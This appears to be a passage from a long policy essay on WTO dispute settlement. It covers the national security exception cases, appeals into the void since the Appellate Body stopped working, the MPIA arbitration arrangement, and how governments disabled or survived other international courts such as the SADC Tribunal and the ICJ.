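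For decades it mattered little who decided whether the security exception applied. A defendant under GATT could block a panel or its report, and *Security Exception in WTO Law* describes a "culture of restraint" in which governments seldom invoked the exception or challenged its use. The WTO's rule of reverse consensus removed the defendant's veto. Once governments also abandoned their restraint, panels had to decide whether the exception applied.

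### Russia's transit restrictions

Ukraine brought the first case in 2016. Russia was forcing trucks and trains carrying Ukrainian goods to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan to detour through Belarus, and it barred some goods from crossing its territory at all. Russia argued that the panel had no jurisdiction once Russia had invoked Article XXI, and it did not defend the restrictions under the ordinary trade rules. The United States, taking part as a third party, accepted that the panel had jurisdiction but called the dispute "non-justiciable", arguing that no legal criteria exist for judging how a government sees its own security.

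The WTO panel in *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019) rejected both arguments. It acknowledged that the grammar of Article XXI could support the self-judging reading, but reasoned that the three circumstances are meant to limit the government's discretion and would limit it very little if the government alone decided whether they existed. The panel added that an outsider can establish whether a war is going on and whether a measure was taken during it. The United States could reply that a self-judging list still forces a government to claim one of the circumstances in public, but that is a weak limit on a government willing to make the claim.

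The panel also relied on the negotiating records of 1947, in particular K. Vandevelde's study of the American delegation's papers. The War Department's representative on the delegation wanted each country to interpret the exception for itself. Other members expected some countries to abuse such a power, and one thought it would be "far better to abandon all work on the Charter" than to include it. The opponents won an internal vote. When the negotiators met in Geneva, a Dutch delegate worried about "a very big loophole" because the Netherlands might call the unsigned peace treaties an emergency and use that to protect its farmers. An American delegate answered that the exception should not be so broad that countries could adopt commercial measures "under the guise of security".

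These records make it hard to accept USTR's claim that the United States has held a "clear and unequivocal position, for over 70 years" against any review. Johnson, in *WTO Panel Finds Against US Section 232 Tariffs, USTR Slams Findings*, calls the claim "at best, a self-serving reinterpretation of history".

One exchange in Geneva gives the United States some support, though. Australia asked whether the dispute procedures would apply to security measures. The American delegate replied that nobody could claim that an action under the exception violated the charter, but that a country harmed by the action should be able to seek "redress of some kind". The panel took this as evidence that the exception was subject to dispute settlement. The reply also fits the later American view that the only proper remedy is compensation. But it concerns actions that fall under the exception, and does not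 settle who decides whether an action does.

The panel's test is strict about whether an emergency exists but gives the government leeway over its security interests and the measures it takes to protect them. An emergency means armed conflict, the threat of it, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Political and economic disputes do not qualify unless they affect defense or public order. The government may define its own essential security interests in good faith, but the less the emergency resembles war, the more precisely it must explain them. Its measures need only be a plausible way to protect those interests. If they are, the government alone decides whether they are necessary.

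Russia passed this test with little effort. It described the emergency only through a "hypothetical question" to the panel about unrest in a neighboring country and the loss of control over a border. When the panel asked how closely this matched reality, Russia's representative pointed to a paragraph in one of Ukraine's reports to the WTO that mentioned the annexation of Crimea and the fighting in the east. The panel called Russia's explanation "minimally satisfactory" and noted that the UN General Assembly had recognized an armed conflict. It also held that responsibility for the emergency was irrelevant, so Russia could justify its restrictions by a conflict in which it had annexed part of the territory of Ukraine, the complainant.

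### The American defeats of December 2022

In 2018, the United States imposed additional duties of 25 percent on steel and 10 percent on aluminium under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports on national security grounds. China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey each challenged the duties, and all four cases ended in rulings on December 9, 2022.

In 2022, the WTO panel hearing China's complaint found that the duties exceeded the tariff ceilings the United States had promised, and that exemptions for countries such as Australia and Brazil broke the rule of equal treatment. The United States had argued that the world's excess capacity to make steel and aluminium was an emergency, citing statements from the G7 and a meeting of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The panel noted that those statements also covered many other economic topics.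 It looked at how the situation had affected international relations and did not find a war or an emergency. According to Third World Network, the result was the same in the other three cases.

The United States had not pressed this defense very hard. *The Curious Case of US Self-Judging, Part 2* (2023) recounts that the United States maintained throughout that the clause was self-judging, and argued only in its closing statements that it had also acted in a time of emergency. The complainants objected to how late this argument came. Offering evidence is awkward for a government that denies a panel's right to review its reasons, because doing so invites the panel to weigh that evidence.

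The ruling on Hong Kong followed on December 21. In 2020 the United States had started requiring goods made there to be marked "China", after determining that Hong Kong was no longer "sufficiently autonomous" for separate treatment. The United States asked the panel only to note that it had invoked the exception, according to the WTO's report on the case. The panel refused, and compared the situation with those that earlier panels had accepted as emergencies. It accepted that the United States and other governments were highly concerned about human rights in Hong Kong, but found that matters had not "escalated to a threshold of requisite gravity", as quoted in The Star's *WTO rules for Hong Kong in its trade dispute with US* (2022).

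On the day of the steel rulings, USTR announced that the United States would "not cede decision-making over its essential security to WTO panels" and did not intend to remove the duties. It responded the same way to the ruling on Hong Kong's labels. The United States then set out to appeal the steel rulings to the Appellate Body, which had no members.

Some critics of the rulings did not share the American view. *Security Exceptions Redux* (2024) warns that a high threshold could lead governments to take harsher measures, such as breaking off economic relations, to show that a real emergency exists. *The National Security Exception at the WTO* (2024) objects that panels concentrate on when a government may act and pay too little attention to what it does. The evidence of an emergency may be secret intelligence that the government will not show to a panel, which makes the threat hard to assess.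 But the measure is public, so a panel can ask whether a tariff that exempts some suppliers and not others looks like a response to a threat.

### From compensation to a bare note

The United States had already told the DSB in December 2018 that a panel could make no finding "other than to note" that it had invoked Article XXI. After its defeats, it tried to get the other members to write this position into WTO law. In January 2023 it said it was "a mistake to begin adjudicating national security at the WTO" and announced that it would seek an authoritative interpretation, which is binding and which only the members can adopt.

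The Biden administration presented the details in a December 2024 paper, which *The U.S. Proposal on How to Handle Disputes on Essential Security Measures* (2024) reproduces in part. The interpretation would let each government decide for itself whether its action was necessary and whether one of the listed circumstances existed. In return, the United States proposed using "non-violation" complaints, which WTO law already allows, for security measures. In such a complaint, a government argues that a measure has deprived it of trade benefits it had bargained for, whether or not the measure breaks a rule.

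Suppose a security tariff costs an exporting country $100 million a year in trade. The exporter would agree not to challenge the security claim. The importer would agree not to contest the loss of benefits, provided the exporter had not already retaliated. An arbitrator would then set the amount, and the exporter could withdraw tariff concessions of equal value. The post supports this approach because non-violation complaints are normally hard to win and may bring a weaker remedy. It also asks whether the United States was ready for all the arbitrations that might follow from its frequent national security claims.

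President Trump's administration repeated the demand in its reform paper of December 2025, which called for a "shared understanding" that would prevent "second-guessing" of security decisions, but the paper did not mention the earlier offer of compensation. The United States objects when WTO members declare themselves developing countries to qualify for lighter obligations, and wants objective criteria for that status. In a footnote, USTR tried to reconcile this with its position on security. It argued that development is measurable, but that only a government can judge what its security interests are, whether they are essential and what it considers necessary to protect them. The panel in the Russian case had left those three judgments largely to the government. The United States had lost on whether the existence of a war or an emergency is equally subjective, and the footnote does not explain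 why it should be.

On March 23, 2026, days before trade ministers met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, the United States again proposed an authoritative interpretation of the security exception. The panel would "limit its report" to noting that a government had invoked the exception in any dispute where one did so. *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* asks whether the Trump administration still regards non-violation complaints as the proper remedy. This matters because the new wording covers "any dispute". Without the promises that accompanied the 2024 proposal, a government might also invoke the exception against a non-violation complaint and leave the injured country without a remedy.

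The American paper also calls litigation over security "futile", because no government will withdraw a measure it considers essential. The United States has behaved that way, but it has also left rulings on ordinary trade rules unimplemented for years, and it doesn't conclude from this that panels should stop hearing those cases.

An authoritative interpretation would in practice need the consent of every member, including those whose exports the tariffs had hit. Opponents could also call it a disguised amendment, because it would make the three circumstances in Article XXI unenforceable. The United States had raised that objection to the 1999 European proposal.

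The Yaoundé conference did not settle the matter. World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026) reports that ministers agreed on neither a declaration nor a work plan for WTO reform. A late draft referred to "differing views on the challenges and solutions", and participants told Third World Network that its drafters had amended it to meet the concerns of the United States, Paraguay, India, Pakistan and Bangladesh. The conference chair recommended that members continue the work in Geneva and aim to adopt the draft in May. This outcome is weak evidence of governments' views on the security proposal, since Down To Earth's *WTO MC14* (2026) reports that the main deadlock was over how long to extend the ban on duties on electronic transmissions.

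### The case for review, and some middle courses

The main objection to a self-judging clause is that it can excuse any breach. Ukraine argued in the transit case that such a clause would let the defendant decide the outcome of its own dispute. The panel agreed that a government's obligations would then depend on "a mere expression of the unilateral will" of that government, and refused to treat the exception as an "incantation" against all scrutiny. China welcomed the steel ruling and called the American tariffs protectionism in the name of national security. Alexander (2023), in *The 2022 U.S. Steel/Aluminum Tariff Ruling*, thinks the main effect of the 2022 decisions was to end the idea that governments have "unfettered discretion" over the exception.

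The danger is greater now that economic and security policy overlap so much. Shaw, the former Trump official, told Congress in March 2026 that the administration had relied on the exception "extensively", and called this flexibility one of the advantages of the current WTO. If a government may treat dependence on foreign steel, medicines or minerals as an emergency and nobody may question it, the government can set aside its tariff promises whenever it wants.

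Still, some deference is sensible. Trade panelists have no special knowledge of military threats, and a government that really fears an attack will not wait for their approval. Singapore proposed a lighter test in the transit case, under which a panel would ask only whether the government had acted in a "non-capricious manner". That test would let a panel reject an absurd security claim, such as one about boots, but probably not a carefully argued one about steel.

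The other middle course is compensation without a finding of breach. The 2024 paper develops this idea most fully, and *Straight to Rebalancing?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also examines it. The idea is attractive because it lets a government keep a measure it considers vital, but discourages false claims by requiring compensation for the disrupted trade. However, the compensation takes the form of retaliation, and a small country's tariffs hardly hurt a large one, so a rich government could invoke security whenever it liked.

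This arrangement would also change less than it seems to, because a government that loses an ordinary WTO case can already keep its measure and suffer retaliation. Under the 2024 plan, the United States would have faced much the same retaliation, and sooner, but without a ruling that it had broken the rules or a recommendation to stop. The Biden administration was willing to let outsiders calculate how much retaliation its security measures warranted, but not to let them judge whether it was entitled to take those measures.

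Security disputes have also made the appeals system harder to repair. According to *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception*, the United States made who may review the use of Article XXI a key sticking point in the reform talks that began after 2022. Even a perfectly disciplined Appellate Body would not have satisfied the United States on this point, because it objects to any review of these decisions, however careful.

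The United States does not object to panels in general. In August 2023 a panel ruled that China had acted illegally when it retaliated against the same steel and aluminium duties, and USTR said it was "pleased". The ruling favoured the United States, but it still shows that the United States was willing to let a panel judge China's tariffs while refusing to let one judge its own security claim in the same conflict. Russia also took different positions in different cases. It told the transit panel that no outsider could question a government's view of its security, yet it brought its own WTO case against the American metal tariffs.

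## Disputes without an appeals tribunal since 2019

The United States appealed the steel rulings of December 2022 to a tribunal that had no members. Trade lawyers call this an appeal into the void. Any WTO member that loses before a panel can make one, so the blockade has also changed the outcome of disputes to which the United States is not a party.

### How to stop a ruling

The losing government appeals before the DSB has adopted the panel's report. The DSB cannot adopt the report until the appeal ends, and the appeal never ends because nobody can hear it. The report remains public but does not bind the loser, and the winner cannot get permission to retaliate. In effect, the loser has regained the veto it had under GATT.

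At the end of 2022, appeals in 25 disputes were pending, according to the WTO's *Annual Report 2023* (2023). The Wikipedia article *Appellate Body* puts the number of blocked rulings at 32 by April 2025, apparently including 11 in disputes brought against the United States. The United States created the opportunity for these appeals, but developing countries, among them China, India, Indonesia and Türkiye, have made more than half of them, according to Naidu (2026) in *Into the Void*, a South Centre paper.

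Not every appellant was stalling. Canada, for example, appealed the 2019 lumber ruling on zeroing while the Appellate Body still had enough members to hear the appeal. Appeals were also routine when the Appellate Body was working, so frequent appeals do not prove bad faith. But the backlog is now an obstacle in itself, because a revived Appellate Body would need more than four years to clear it at its old pace of about seven appeals a year.

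Some governments postpone adoption instead. A panel ruled for Taiwan against India's technology tariffs in April 2023, and three years later the two governments got their ninth postponement, until October 27, 2026. In July 2026 a panel found against Türkiye's additional 40 percent duty on Chinese electric vehicles. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye disputes WTO panel findings on auto import measures*, Türkiye's trade ministry stressed that the report was not final. China and Türkiye then asked the DSB to wait until December 17 while they looked for a settlement, the WTO reports. Türkiye can still appeal into the void if the talks fail, which gives China a reason to accept less than the panel awarded it.

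### Nickel ore and stainless steel

In January 2020 Indonesia, the world's largest nickel producer, banned exports of raw nickel ore so that companies would process it in the country. The European Union, whose steelmakers use nickel to make stainless steel, challenged the ban. A panel ruled for the EU in November 2022. Indonesia appealed the next month to the Appellate Body, which could not hear the case.

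The EU had repeatedly invited Indonesia to arbitrate appeals instead, according to *EU Statements at the Dispute Settlement Body Meeting* (2026), published by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. Indonesia did not accept.

Three years later they swapped roles. In October 2025 a panel ruled against EU duties on Indonesian stainless steel. The EU appealed on November 21. Indonesia filed its own appeal six days later and said it was disappointed that the EU had not offered arbitration. The EU told the DSB that it was "puzzled" by this, given its earlier offers. It also said that it found the panel's reasoning unpersuasive and did not expect other panels to rely on it.

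The dispute leaves open whether an importer may attribute one country's subsidy to another. The EU wanted to offset Chinese support for Indonesian producers, but the agreement on subsidies is unclear on this point. The United States, which was not a party to the dispute, thinks an importer may do so, because the text refers to a contribution by "a government", which need not be the exporter's own. China replies that the definition of a subsidy has territorial limits. Kanth reports that the United States called the panel's findings incorrect at the DSB meeting in February 2026, though its own blockade kept anyone from reversing them.

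Since February 2021, EU law has let the EU retaliate when a panel has ruled in its favor and the losing government files an appeal that cannot be heard and refuses arbitration. In 2023 the European Commission consulted companies about using this power in a dispute over nickel. The legal basis is doubtful, because the WTO's Dispute Settlement Understanding forbids members to retaliate without the Dispute Settlement Body's permission. Few other governments have markets large enough to copy the EU.

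Still, the EU and Indonesia remain open to adjudication. According to Kanth's *Trade* (2026), the EU announced an agreement in June 2026 on how to handle the next stage of Indonesia's palm oil case against it, including possible arbitration of an appeal.

### The ruling on American clean energy credits

In February 2026, the United States appealed a case in which it had not denied breaking the rules. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 gives tax credits to clean energy projects and increases them for projects that use only American steel and iron and a share of American components that rises from 40 to 55 percent. China filed a complaint in March 2024.

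The United States' only defense was the GATT's exception for measures that protect "public morals", on the grounds that Americans morally object to unfair competition. On January 30, 2026, the panel found that the bonuses had not been designed for that purpose. As Naidu recounts, members of the government and Congress had defended them as strengthening energy security, supply chains and manufacturing. The steel rule excluded allies such as Japan and Canada, while the rule on components allowed some Chinese parts. Projects that used foreign steel still got the basic credit, which would be odd if the steel were morally objectionable.

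The panel recommended that the United States withdraw the bonuses by October 1, 2026, according to ARY News' *WTO panel backs China in case against US clean energy subsidies*. The appeal kept that recommendation from taking effect. The chair took the report off the February 24 meeting's agenda because of the appeal, according to the WTO's account, which SUFE, a university in Shanghai, reposted as *Panel to review Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles* (2026). China expressed disappointment, and the United States complained that the panel had avoided meaningful findings on China's dominance in renewable energy. The EU acknowledged members' right to appeal, but said that using it now meant "effectively blocking this dispute".

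Todd Tucker of the Roosevelt Institute, an American think tank, argued that the GATT's environmental exceptions would have been a more plausible defense. He thinks the Trump administration preferred losing to defending Biden's climate policy. Naidu adds that the quality of a legal defense matters less when a government can keep the measure after losing.

Naidu overstates the scale of the breach, however, by valuing the prohibited subsidies at hundreds of billions of dollars. The estimates cited cover all of the Act's energy provisions, but the panel ruled against only the bonus for American content. China also challenged a tax credit for electric vehicles but dropped that claim after Congress ended the credit in 2025. Governments sometimes withdraw a disputed measure for their own reasons, regardless of the litigation.

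### Fewer cases, and perhaps cheaper breaches

Governments have kept filing complaints. They started 13 disputes in 2025, up from 10 in 2024, according to MLex's *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform, annual report says* (2026). The trade law blog post *2025 Had the Most WTO Complaints Since 2019* (2026) notes that six of the complaints concerned the Trump administration's tariffs. Two others were the first China had brought against India.

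New WTO disputes have fallen from about 24 a year before late 2019 to about 8 a year since. The WTO numbers disputes in order, and the nickel case, which the EU filed in November 2019, is number 592, while Brazil's 2026 complaint about American duties is number 646. The blockade is not the only cause of the decline. In *Litigating Rivalry*, Comerma (2026) studied 327 disputes brought against the United States, the EU, China and Russia between 1995 and September 2025, and found that complaints against the United States and the EU were most frequent in the WTO's early years.

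Comerma concludes that governments still find litigation useful, both to enforce the rules and to gain leverage in negotiations. A panel can establish the facts, embarrass the defendant and strengthen the complainant's position in talks, even if its report never becomes binding.

*Unappealable but not Unappealing*, which the law professor Robert Howse wrote before the WTO's ministerial conference of early 2024, argues that members' steady use of panels shows confidence in them. Howse read all the panel rulings issued since the Appellate Body stopped working and found that panels still generally followed its case law. Governments rarely asked them to do otherwise, even on controversial points. Some people in Washington had hoped that panels would drop the Appellate Body's interpretations on those points once it was gone.

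Howse also warns against nostalgia for the old system. The Europeans did not comply with rulings on bananas and hormone-treated beef despite years of retaliation. Antigua won the right to suspend American intellectual property rights after a dispute about internet gambling, but never found a way to use it. Most trade still follows the WTO's tariff commitments. Litigation that took up to three years could not have solved the pandemic shortages of medical goods.

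Naidu argues that, without a working appeals tribunal, any government willing to accept some damage to its reputation can now choose not to comply. The change matters most to countries whose exports depend on a larger economy's restraint, although many of them could not retaliate effectively before either.

Both views fit the evidence. A government that has lost a minor case may comply because it wants others to respect panels too. *Appeals after the Appellate Body*, a study of 2020 to 2022, describes two cases, about European steel safeguards and Costa Rica's avocado restrictions, in which the parties had agreed to arbitrate appeals but then decided not to appeal. In a third, about Thai cigarette taxes and customs rules, a facilitator helped the parties to settle. But a government can still appeal into the void to protect the measures it most wants to keep, such as the nickel ban. A count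 of complaints also omits breaches that went unchallenged because the injured government thought a ruling would be useless.

### Appeals by agreement

The main substitute for the Appellate Body is the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA), which a group of WTO members created in April 2020. Article 25 of the DSU allows two governments to settle a dispute by arbitration if both agree. Members of the MPIA promise to use that article for appeals in disputes among themselves.

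Okim and Akpamgbo (2025) describe the procedure in *The Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement*. If Canada brings a complaint against Japan, which is also a member, the two governments sign an arbitration agreement for that dispute within 60 days of the panel's creation. Once they have seen the panel's conclusions, either can ask the panel to suspend its work, at least 10 days before its final report is due to circulate. Suspension keeps the report from going to the DSB, where the loser could have blocked it by appealing to the empty tribunal.

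If Japan lost, it then has 20 days to appeal, and Canada has five more days to file its own appeal. Written responses are due on day 18 of the appeal, and comments from other governments are due on day 21. The hearing takes place between days 30 and 45, and the arbitrators should issue their award by day 90. The award binds both governments immediately, without a vote in the DSB.

Three arbitrators from a pool of ten hear each appeal. *MPIA Update* (2025) quotes Joost Pauwelyn, one of the ten, on how the participating WTO members renewed half the pool in June 2025. They chose five names at random, reappointed one and replaced the other four. They made the appointments by consensus, the same rule that let the United States empty the Appellate Body. Consensus has worked so far because every member with a veto had chosen to join.

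Under the founding document, the arbitrators should address only issues that the parties have raised and that are necessary to resolve the dispute. They can limit the length of written arguments and hearings, and suggest that a party drop its claims about how the panel assessed the facts. They need the parties' agreement to take longer than 90 days.

By April 2026 the MPIA had produced two awards. The first, in December 2022, concerned Colombia's anti-dumping duties on frozen fries from Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands. The second, in July 2025, concerned Chinese court orders in patent disputes. The EU and Türkiye, which does not belong to the MPIA, had also used the same method and pool of arbitrators in a case about medicines. Colombia was still working on compliance with the first award in February 2026, so even a ruling that nobody can block can take years to carry out.

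### Better discipline, similar powers

The MPIA addresses several American complaints about procedure. The arbitrators in the frozen fries case finished within 90 days, and the rule limiting arbitrators to necessary issues is meant to prevent the long advisory passages to which the United States objected.

The arbitrators in that case also gave real effect to Article 17.6, the deference clause that never led the Appellate Body to uphold zeroing. Howse thinks they arguably handled the clause better than the Appellate Body had. This suggests that what looked like a fault in the treaty came partly from the habits of the people who interpreted it.

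The Chinese patent case is less reassuring. Chinese courts had ordered patent owners not to pursue related lawsuits in other countries. The EU argued that these orders broke the WTO's agreement on intellectual property, but a panel ruled for China. *The WTO's Tale of Two Dispute Systems* (Lari-Williams, 2026) reports that the arbitrators reversed the panel because they thought the agreement implied a duty not to frustrate other members' systems for protecting patents.

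There are good arguments for that duty, including that a country's promise to protect patents would do little if another country's courts could stop owners from enforcing them. But the arbitrators inferred the duty from what the text implied, so the losing party could say it had never agreed to it. The United States had objected to the same kind of reasoning by the Appellate Body. American patent owners may well benefit from this ruling, but the same method could produce obligations that the United States dislikes in the next case.

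Okim and Akpamgbo worry that the arbitrators could become lawmakers, because the DSB cannot reject their awards and later arbitrators are likely to follow them. Losing the DSB's vote matters little in practice, since members had never used it to reject a ruling. The concern about precedent is stronger, because Howse found that the arbitrators started from the old case law, although they were willing to develop it. The arrangement therefore preserves much of what the United States tried to escape, and the American delegation has criticised it for repeating the Appellate Body's overreach.

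The MPIA members' *Joint statement by WTO Members participating in the MPIA* (2026) lists 34 participants, including China, Japan, Brazil, Canada and the United Kingdom. The EU counts as one participant, and adding its 27 member states brings the total to 61 of the WTO's 166 members. Shortly before the last three joined, in March 2026, the EU put the members' share of world trade at close to 60 percent.

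The United States, India, Indonesia, Korea and Türkiye remain outside the MPIA. Of the ten developing countries that Naidu lists as known for appealing into the void, only China and Pakistan had joined by March 2026. The MPIA works best among governments that were already willing to accept a final ruling, and it cannot help a country whose opponent prefers to keep its veto.

India argues that the MPIA, an appeals arrangement among willing members, undermines the WTO's tradition of consensus and will take pressure off the United States to restore the Appellate Body. The MPIA's founders did intend it to last only until the Appellate Body was restored. But that pressure has not worked so far, so India is asking countries to give up working appeals in return for a restoration that looks unlikely.

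Howse has suggested a new appeals tribunal that most WTO members would accept in advance, while the United States could accept its authority case by case. The International Court of Justice retains influence under a similar arrangement. The other members would have a permanent tribunal that did not need American consent to each ruling, but exporters would have no reliable remedy against the United States, which has faced more WTO complaints than any other country.

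### Reform talks without a tribunal

After negotiators missed their 2024 deadline, general WTO reform took priority over dispute settlement. At the Yaoundé conference in March 2026, the chair of the Dispute Settlement Body reported support for resuming work on dispute settlement "once the time is right and members are ready".

The EU, the MPIA's most active promoter, was also in no hurry to resume talks. In its proposed work program for WTO reform, it mentioned dispute settlement only in a footnote, writing that talks should resume after progress on other reforms "and when the conditions are right". Naidu reads this as an attempt to use the tribunal's restoration as leverage on subjects where the EU has a stronger position. The EU may instead have judged that the United States would not negotiate seriously. Peter Van den Bossche, a former Appellate Body chair quoted by Lari-Williams, expected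 no meaningful progress on appeals while Trump was president.

After the conference, Brazil's ambassador, Guilherme de Aguiar Patriota, took over as chair of the DSB and restarted discussions in June. Brazil had already proposed a modest first step in December 2025, a political promise not to appeal into the void. The United States wanted members to replace the monthly proposal on appointments with a reform discussion that did not simply call for "restoring an Appellate Body with all of its fundamental problems".

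Dispute settlement remains separate from the main WTO reform talks, which by October 2026 had four tracks: decision-making, development, a "level playing field" and what the WTO (2026) calls "foundational issues". Trade β Blog (2026) describes the wider talks as "rich in ideas, but poor (so far) in prospects of agreement".

The DSB's information sessions in October and November 2026 also covered alternatives to litigation and access for developing countries. The most far-reaching option discussed was to make panel reports final, which would end appeals into the void by abolishing appeals. All members together could amend the DSU to do this, or pairs of governments could agree to it for their own disputes. In 2019, for example, Indonesia and Viet Nam agreed not to appeal a future compliance ruling in a steel dispute if the Appellate Body could not hear the case.

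Making panel reports final would speed up disputes and remove the standing tribunal that the United States opposes. It would also leave no safeguard against badly reasoned reports, which the Appellate Body was created to correct. Different panels could also read the same rule differently, as they did on zeroing. The EU raised this concern after the ruling on American tax credits, pointing out that "there is only one Article XX in the GATT" and that it is the same for everyone.

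Sumana and Van den Bossche (2025) conclude in *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement* that many ideas discussed in the reform talks would weaken appellate review. They would prefer to improve the MPIA and eventually extend it to all members.

The United States might not accept final panel reports either. It objects less to panels than to the Appellate Body, but it would lose the veto it used against the rulings on its metal tariffs and tax credits.

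## Other international courts that governments disabled, left or kept

Zimbabwe disabled a court in southern Africa in much the same way nine years before the Appellate Body stopped hearing appeals. Most other attacks on international courts either fail or end with one angry government leaving. The outcome has depended more on the rules for filling judges' seats than on how angry a ruling made a government.

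### Zimbabwe and the SADC Tribunal

The Southern African Development Community (SADC), a bloc of 15 states at the time, had a Tribunal that could hear individuals' complaints against governments. Michael Campbell, a white farmer whose land Zimbabwe was seizing under President Robert Mugabe's land reform, brought its first major case in 2007. *Backlash against International Courts in West, East and Southern Africa* (Alter, Gathii and Helfer, 2016) uses interviews and documents to reconstruct what followed.

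The Tribunal first had to decide whether it could hear human rights cases. The SADC treaty commits members to "human rights, democracy and the rule of law", but Zimbabwe argued that no court could enforce those words until the members had adopted a separate protocol. Experts who worked on the Tribunal's founding protocol had considered adding human rights to its mandate and decided against it. The judges dismissed the objection in a few words, and in November 2008 they ruled that Zimbabwe had denied the farmers access to the courts, discriminated against them by race and failed to pay fair compensation. Alter and colleagues think the judges could reasonably have declined the case. Zimbabwe's complaint resembled the American one about the Appellate Body, since a tribunal had turned general wording into an obligation that the government said it had not accepted.

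Mugabe called the ruling "absolute nonsense". Zimbabwe's justice minister argued that the Tribunal had never legally existed, because fewer than two-thirds of the members had ratified its protocol. An independent review later rejected that argument, but Zimbabwe could also block the Tribunal's judges, because appointing or renewing one required every member's consent. The protocol did not say what happened if a term ended and the seat stayed empty. At a summit in August 2010, the leaders did not renew five judges whose terms were ending. The four who remained were too few to accept new cases.

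Justice ministers recommended reappointing the judges, and later proposed a compromise that kept access for individuals. Zimbabwe, one of 15 member states, blocked both. Once the judges' contracts had expired, the other governments could revive the Tribunal only on terms that Mugabe would accept. A new protocol, which nine leaders signed in August 2014, allows only states to bring cases. In *Law Society of South Africa and Others v President of the Republic* (2018), the Constitutional Court of South Africa held that the country's president had acted unconstitutionally by signing the protocol, but the ruling did not restore the old Tribunal.

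Two other African courts survived similar attacks. In 2009 the Gambia tried to narrow the powers of the West African bloc's court, which had found the Gambia responsible for torturing a journalist, but the other governments refused. In 2006 Kenya wanted to abolish the East African court after it issued an injunction about an election to the regional parliament. Uganda and Tanzania refused but accepted an appeals chamber, short filing deadlines and new grounds for removing judges.

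Alter and colleagues give much of the credit to lawyers' groups and, in West Africa, to officials who publicised the plans and insisted on proper procedure. They note in a footnote that a judge on the West African court stays in office until a successor is appointed. That rule looks at least as important, because it meant the Gambia could not have emptied the court by refusing to agree to new judges.

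### North American panels without panellists

The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), in force from 1994, had no standing court. The United States, Canada and Mexico were supposed to form a new panel for each dispute. In the late 1990s Mexico wanted a panel to rule on how much sugar it could sell in the United States. The United States relied on disputed side letters to keep the amount low, and was avoiding a ruling rather than reacting to one.

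If a government refused to choose panellists, NAFTA let the other side have them drawn by lot from a roster, as Brookings' *Developments in USMCA dispute settlement* explains. But all three governments had to agree on the roster, and they never did. Mexico therefore needed the help of the government it was suing, and did not get it. *Access to Trade Justice* (Lester, Manak and Arpas, 2018) warned that without a working dispute process the obligations in a trade agreement "may not be worth much".

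After the sugar dispute, governments stopped using these panels and took some of their disputes to the WTO. *Barriers to Panel Composition in RTA Dispute Settlement* explains why defendants under trade agreements generally are tempted to block panels. The usual remedy is to end the illegal measure, not to pay for past harm, so delay lets the defendant keep the measure longer.

The three governments replaced NAFTA with the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA) in 2020. The United States had proposed making disputes between governments "less legal and more diplomatic", according to the Baker Institute's *The United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement*. The final agreement instead prevents a government from blocking the roster of panellists. Each government names up to ten, and if the three cannot agree on a roster within a month of the agreement taking effect, everyone they have named is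 on it. House Democrats had pressed for the amendment that added this rule because they wanted enforceable labour rules. The governments signed the amendment on December 10, 2019, just as the Appellate Body was losing its quorum.

The panels now work. One ruled against Mexico's restrictions on genetically modified corn in December 2024, and IATP (2025), a campaign group that sided with Mexico, complained that the panel's definition of trade effects was "overly broad". So new panels do not end accusations of overreach. But the Trump administration accepted North American panels that it could not block while it was emptying the Appellate Body. A panel that disbands after one case has less chance to build up precedent, and the United States also wanted to use the panels against Mexico.

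### The United States leaves the World Court's general jurisdiction

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the main court of the United Nations, can decide a dispute only if both states have consented. A state may consent in advance to cases from any other state that has done the same, and the United States did so in 1946.

In April 1984 Nicaragua was preparing to sue the United States at the International Court of Justice for supporting armed rebels and mining its harbours. On April 6 Secretary of State George Shultz wrote to the UN to exclude disputes with Central American countries, with immediate effect, from the declaration by which the United States had accepted the court's jurisdiction. Nicaragua filed its case three days later. The declaration had promised six months' notice of termination, and the court held that the letter could not block the case (International Court of Justice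 1984).

The United States stopped taking part in the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua*, and on October 7, 1985 it announced that it was ending its general consent to the court's jurisdiction. It argued that the judges had misread the rules on their jurisdiction and that the court itself had changed. The judges ruled against it anyway in 1986. The American declaration accepting the court's jurisdiction excluded certain disputes under multilateral treaties, and the judges applied that exclusion by eleven votes to four. They then decided the case largely under customary international law, the unwritten rules that bind states without a treaty. They found that it contained similar limits on the use of force, so the exclusion made little difference to the result.

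The United States could withdraw its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction on its own, and doing so affected only its own cases. The court continued to hear other cases, and the United States also gave up its ability to sue under the general clause. The Stimson Center's *Boosting the Reach and Resilience of International Justice Institutions* counts 74 states that accept the court's jurisdiction in general terms. The United Kingdom is the only permanent member of the Security Council that does. A court that depends on consent can last a long time, but much of its work will not involve the most powerful governments.

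A government that never joined a court cannot block appointments to it or withdraw from it. The United States never joined the International Criminal Court, which Secretary of State Marco Rubio has pledged to "dismantle". According to CIVICUS Lens' *International Criminal Court*, the administration is using diplomatic and economic pressure to get member states to quit, and some are already leaving.

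### Two European courts that survived

In 2005 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain could not deny the vote to every convicted prisoner. Britain needed only to let some prisoners vote to comply, but the ruling became a symbol of foreign judges overriding Parliament. In 2011 the House of Commons voted 234 to 22 to keep the ban. In a survey that year, only 24 percent of the British public agreed that their country should stay under the court. In 2012, while chairing the Council of Europe, the organisation behind the court, Britain proposed reforms to limit the judges' reach, but the other governments weakened them.

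Britain could not do alone what Zimbabwe had done. A parliamentary assembly elects the judges of the European Court of Human Rights by majority vote, and they stay in office until their successors take over. Every member state had to ratify any change to the court's treaty. Britain could have left, and many Conservatives wanted to, but it stayed and eventually made a small change, letting prisoners on temporary release vote.

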